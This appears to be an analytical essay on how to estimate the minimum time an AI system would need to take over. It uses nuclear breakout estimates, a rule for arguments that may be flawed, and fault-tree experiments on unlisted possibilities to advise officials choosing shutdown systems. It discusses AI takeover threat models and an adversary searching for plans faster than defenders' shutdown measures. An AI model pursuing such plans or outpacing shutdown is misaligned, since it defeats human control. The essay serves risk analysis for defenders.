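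Comparative claims can hold even when the underlying estimates are wrong. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald and based on unnamed sources, reports that before June 2025 US agencies thought Iran could produce the uranium and build a bomb in three to six months. After the strikes, they thought it would need nine to 12. If both estimates allowed two months too many for the same stage of the work, both would be wrong, but the delay would still be about six months. The delay would be much shorter if Iran had a working enrichment plant that nobody had bombed.

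### When people dispute the condition

People who disagree about how fast an AI takeover could be often disagree about whether the adversary needs a large robot workforce. A timing claim that assumes it does can't settle that disagreement. It may even mislead, because people can easily shorten "at least five years for plans that need a billion new robots" to "at least five years" when they repeat it. The Arms Control Association made a similar complaint about breakout time, which people take to mean the time needed to build a bomb, although it covers only the time needed to produce the uranium for one.

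But stating the condition makes the dispute easier to investigate. Someone who expects a takeover within a year and someone who expects it to take ten may agree about the ten doublings but disagree about how fast factories can copy themselves. Engineers can gather evidence on the copying speed. Or the two may agree about the factories, while one of them thinks an AI system could rely on human workers until the takeover was complete. Better figures for robot production wouldn't settle that disagreement, so they would do better to discuss how long people would keep cooperating.

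Defenders can also sometimes make a condition true. The Iran negotiators couldn't know whether Iran would use its declared plants, but they could limit the machines and uranium there and send inspectors to check. A State Department official later called breakout "a useful metric" for setting negotiating goals, though it didn't measure everything Iran might do. The one-year breakout time also helped governments plan. Heinonen estimated that inspectors would catch an open violation within about two weeks but would need at least three months to confirm a concealed one from environmental samples, which would leave governments at most nine months to respond.

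Inspectors could count robots and robot factories, probably with less trouble than they have finding centrifuges, but they couldn't check whether an AI system would need the robots to take over. A government that counts a million robots can be confident that nobody will have a billion a month later, unless robots can double every three days. It still can't conclude from this that it has more than a month to prevent a takeover.

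## Allowing for plans that nobody has listed

A government that has counted a million robots still has to decide how quickly it must be able to shut down an AI system. Officials may have to choose between a shutdown system that works in a day and a cheaper one that takes two months. Hearing that nobody has ruled out a faster plan by the AI doesn't help them choose. They need a way to use a timing estimate while allowing for plans the analysts may have missed.

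### A rule for arguments that may be flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a rule for a similar problem. They were worried about scientific reports that put tiny probabilities on disasters, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. A report like that gives only the probability of the disaster if the report's own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

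P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. You think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck.

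The same rule works for timing. In the 100-day project, the purchase plan takes 35 days with the fast designer, and the analysts know of nothing quicker. Let X be "completed within 30 days". If their argument is sound, they put the chance of X at 0.001, in case the known steps go unusually fast. They are 90% sure that it is sound. If it isn't, they put the chance of X at 0.2. The result is

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0009 + 0.02 = 0.0209

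That is about 2%, or 21 times the analysts' original figure, and 96% of it comes from the second term. All the inputs are made up, so we should check how the result changes with different ones.

| Chance the argument is sound | Chance of X if it is | Chance of X if it isn't | Overall chance of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 2.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.000001 | 0.2 | 2.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.3% |
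| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 29% |

In the second row, the analysts' estimate for the known plans is a thousand times smaller, but the overall chance barely changes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophes. Even if the physics is good, the chance that somebody has made a mistake is far larger than that.

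The last row is different because the known plans already have a decent chance of finishing in time, so unlisted plans matter very little. Doubting the argument lowers the total slightly, from 30% to 29%. This answers the objection that a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues accept that point for arguments in general, but when an argument puts the chance of something near zero, almost any other estimate will be higher.

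The 0.2 is the chance that a flaw in the argument leads to X, which requires that a plan taking less than 30 days exists, that the adversary finds it, and that the adversary carries it out successfully. If those chances are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, each assuming the ones before it, they multiply to 0.2. A flawed argument doesn't guarantee that a faster plan exists, because some flaws, such as forgetting about a refit, mean the project will take longer than the analysts estimated. The first chance is about T*, the shortest possible time, and the other two are about the adversary. Keeping them separate helps because evidence that an AI system is very clever should raise the second without necessarily changing the first.

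### Where a timing argument is likely to break

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can be wrong. Calculation errors are more common than one might hope. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, and Ord and colleagues think one mistake in a thousand is a reasonable guess for a simple calculation in a risk report. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, estimated the chance of a certain kind of disaster at below two in a billion per year, in a calculation of about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

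The safety case for that collider turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and Moon had survived billions of years of similar collisions with cosmic rays. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, even if most planets hadn't. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and still got a very low risk.

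Models fail when somebody leaves out something that matters. The designers of the nuclear bomb tested at Castle Bravo in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium in the fuel. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age. His physics of heat flow was sound, but he had left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet.

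The weak part of a timing argument is nearly always its model, the claim that every plan must include a certain step. The physical laws that set minimum times are very well tested, and adding up days is easy to check, but this claim has usually been tested far less than either. Being 90% sure of it may be too confident.

A second argument can help if it would still hold when the first one failed. If two arguments each have an independent 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1%, and the 2.1% in the example falls to 0.3%. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's much bigger machine, did something like this. It argued first that any black holes would quickly evaporate, and then that even long-lived ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, which they would need to do to be dangerous. Finally, it argued that if black holes could be both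 stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

It is easier to claim independence than to achieve it. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems, and one fire damaged all five because their cables ran close together. Two teams of analysts who read the same books and worry about the same takeover stories may well miss the same plan.

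### Cars that won't start

Anyone using the rule has to guess how much the list leaves out, and an experiment suggests that people guess too low. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied the tree diagrams that engineers use to sort the ways a system can fail into branches. One group of college students saw a tree for a car that won't start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus a seventh called "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches missing. The researchers warned every group that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

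If the students with the shorter trees had noticed what was missing, they would have moved its whole share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results, including those for professional mechanics.

| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share "other" should have had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | none | 7.8% | |
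| Students | 29 | starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 13 | none | 6.0% | |
| Mechanics | 16 | starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first of the shortened trees, "other" should have grown sixfold but didn't quite double. The students gave most of the missing share to branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. A second study found the same thing, and also found that people who saw a shortened tree gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. That result is more worrying for timing, because a short list of takeover plans may make a takeover itself seem less likely.

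Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", while the two student groups moved 16% and 28%. But there were only 29 mechanics. A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't adjust fully.

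Psychologists have argued about the cause ever since. Slovic and colleagues proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily it comes to mind, and a missing branch doesn't come to mind. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two alternatives. One is ambiguity, where people may be unsure which branch a problem belongs to and count a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. The other is credibility, where people may trust whoever drew up the list to have included everything important.

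*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) reports evidence that none of the earlier explanations is enough. It suggests that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little. Someone who never adjusted would give each of seven categories 14% and each of four categories 25%. If three of the seven were removed from the list, that person would raise "other" from 14% to 25%, although consistency would require 57% because "other" would now include the three removed categories. Knowing the subject reduced the bias, but leading experts in decision analysis had it too.

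If this explanation is right, the students who saw the full tree were probably biased too, so their answers are a poor standard for judging the others. The "should have had" figures come from those answers, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates depend on how the list is drawn up, but not what the right estimates were.

Drawing up a better list may not fix the problem, because people's estimates can depend on how the list is divided. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch more weight when they saw it split in two. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's theory predicts that describing a possibility in more detail generally makes it seem more probable, although Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski tested the prediction and didn't find the effect. An analyst who divides "unlisted routes" into five named kinds may get a higher estimate without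 having learned anything. Giving a range doesn't avoid the problem, because in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people's lower and upper estimates also depended on the number of categories.

Takeover plans are a harder case than car faults, because nobody can remember a plan that no human has thought of. Most of the students had presumably met or heard of an ignition problem and only had to remember it.

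### What could change the estimate

Thinking faster or better than people mainly helps an adversary find a fast plan if one exists. The likelihood that an unlisted one exists depends more on how well people understand the domain. For Rubik's Cube, the chance of a faster unlisted method is about as low as the chance of an error in the proof of how many moves are needed. An analyst timing a takeover has no such proof and should be much less confident that no faster plan exists.

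Analysts can roughly estimate how complete their list is by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 12 routes, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If it also found about half of all the routes, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 16 between them, so they have probably missed about four. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch are marked.

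The fish method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but some routes are harder to find than others. If both teams find the obvious routes and neither finds the obscure ones, their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate also counts only routes that such teams could find, and it doesn't measure how fast the missing ones are. Still, two lists with hardly any overlap would be strong evidence that many routes remain to be found.

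Past errors are another guide, but famous failures like the CIA's estimate of the Soviet bomb don't give a failure rate, because they leave out the estimates that were right. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, a rate known because someone counted the dams that held as well as the ones that burst. Researchers could work out a failure rate for timing estimates the same way, by collecting published claims that something would take at least a given time, including the claims that turned out to be right.

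There is good evidence that people are often too sure of their estimates. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave ranges they thought had a 98% chance of containing the true value, but the ranges missed it 20 to 50% of the time. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed. An analyst who says 0.001 should probably be less sure of that figure too.

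Estimates can also be too high. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely danger can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. Their example is the biologists who first raised the remote risks of recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) and soon regretted it because the scariest scenarios got the most publicity. Someone who has spent years reading about AI takeovers may find an estimate of 0.2 natural for similar reasons.

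### Does the number mean anything?

A sceptic can fairly complain that the 2% is just the analyst's opinion of fast takeovers put through a formula. Someone who already expects them enters 0.2 and gets 2.1%, while someone who finds them fanciful enters 0.0001 and gets 0.09%. Both used the same rule and timing estimate, and they disagree as much as before. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what value to give the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. People may also repeat the 2% as if somebody had measured it.

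The usual reply is that leaving out the second term is the same as setting it to zero. An analyst who gives 0.0009 as the overall chance has assumed that if the argument is wrong, the adversary never finishes within 30 days. Hardly anyone believes that, and even a rough estimate of 0.2 is better than zero.

The sceptic can answer that you don't have to give an overall chance. You can just state the estimate and say that it assumes there are no other routes. That is a good answer for an analyst, but the officials have to buy one shutdown system or the other. If they choose the one that takes two months, they are betting that a 30-day takeover is unlikely enough to ignore, whether or not anyone writes down a probability.

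*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point by comparing warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, which also had no large statistical trials behind them. People who manage risks often have to use rough, disputed probabilities based on expert judgement, and they can't avoid this when doing nothing is itself one of the choices. In *Three Problems in Formal Epistemology*, Knab (2018) defends the view that reasoning with probabilities is consistent with looking for explanations nobody has thought of yet. This makes it legitimate to assign a probability to plans nobody has listed, but doesn't determine what that probability should be.

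Another worry is that the rule would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that any action is perfectly safe. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. We can't rule out that dropping it will destroy the world, but we have no more reason to fear that than to fear the consequences of not dropping it, so the two risks cancel. A capable adversary looking for a fast plan is different, because its search gives us a reason to expect trouble in one direction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true, but the size of these claimed probabilities gives a sceptic who thinks they are exaggerated no reason to be persuaded.

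Officials often don't need an exact number. Suppose they would pay for the one-day system if the chance of a takeover within 30 days were above 1%. With the other inputs as before, the chance of X if the argument is flawed would have to be above about 9%, because 0.0009 + 0.1 × 0.091 = 0.01. Ord and colleagues do a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and there is one chance in 10,000 that the safety argument is flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to be that confident.

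Two advisers who put the chance at 20% and 50% therefore don't need to settle their disagreement, since both would buy the one-day system. A third who puts it at 5% would not, and the other two should ask why. If the third adviser doubts that a plan under 30 days exists, another team of analysts could look for one. If all three agree that one probably exists but disagree about whether the AI system could find it, listing more plans won't help, and they would do better to test what the system can do.
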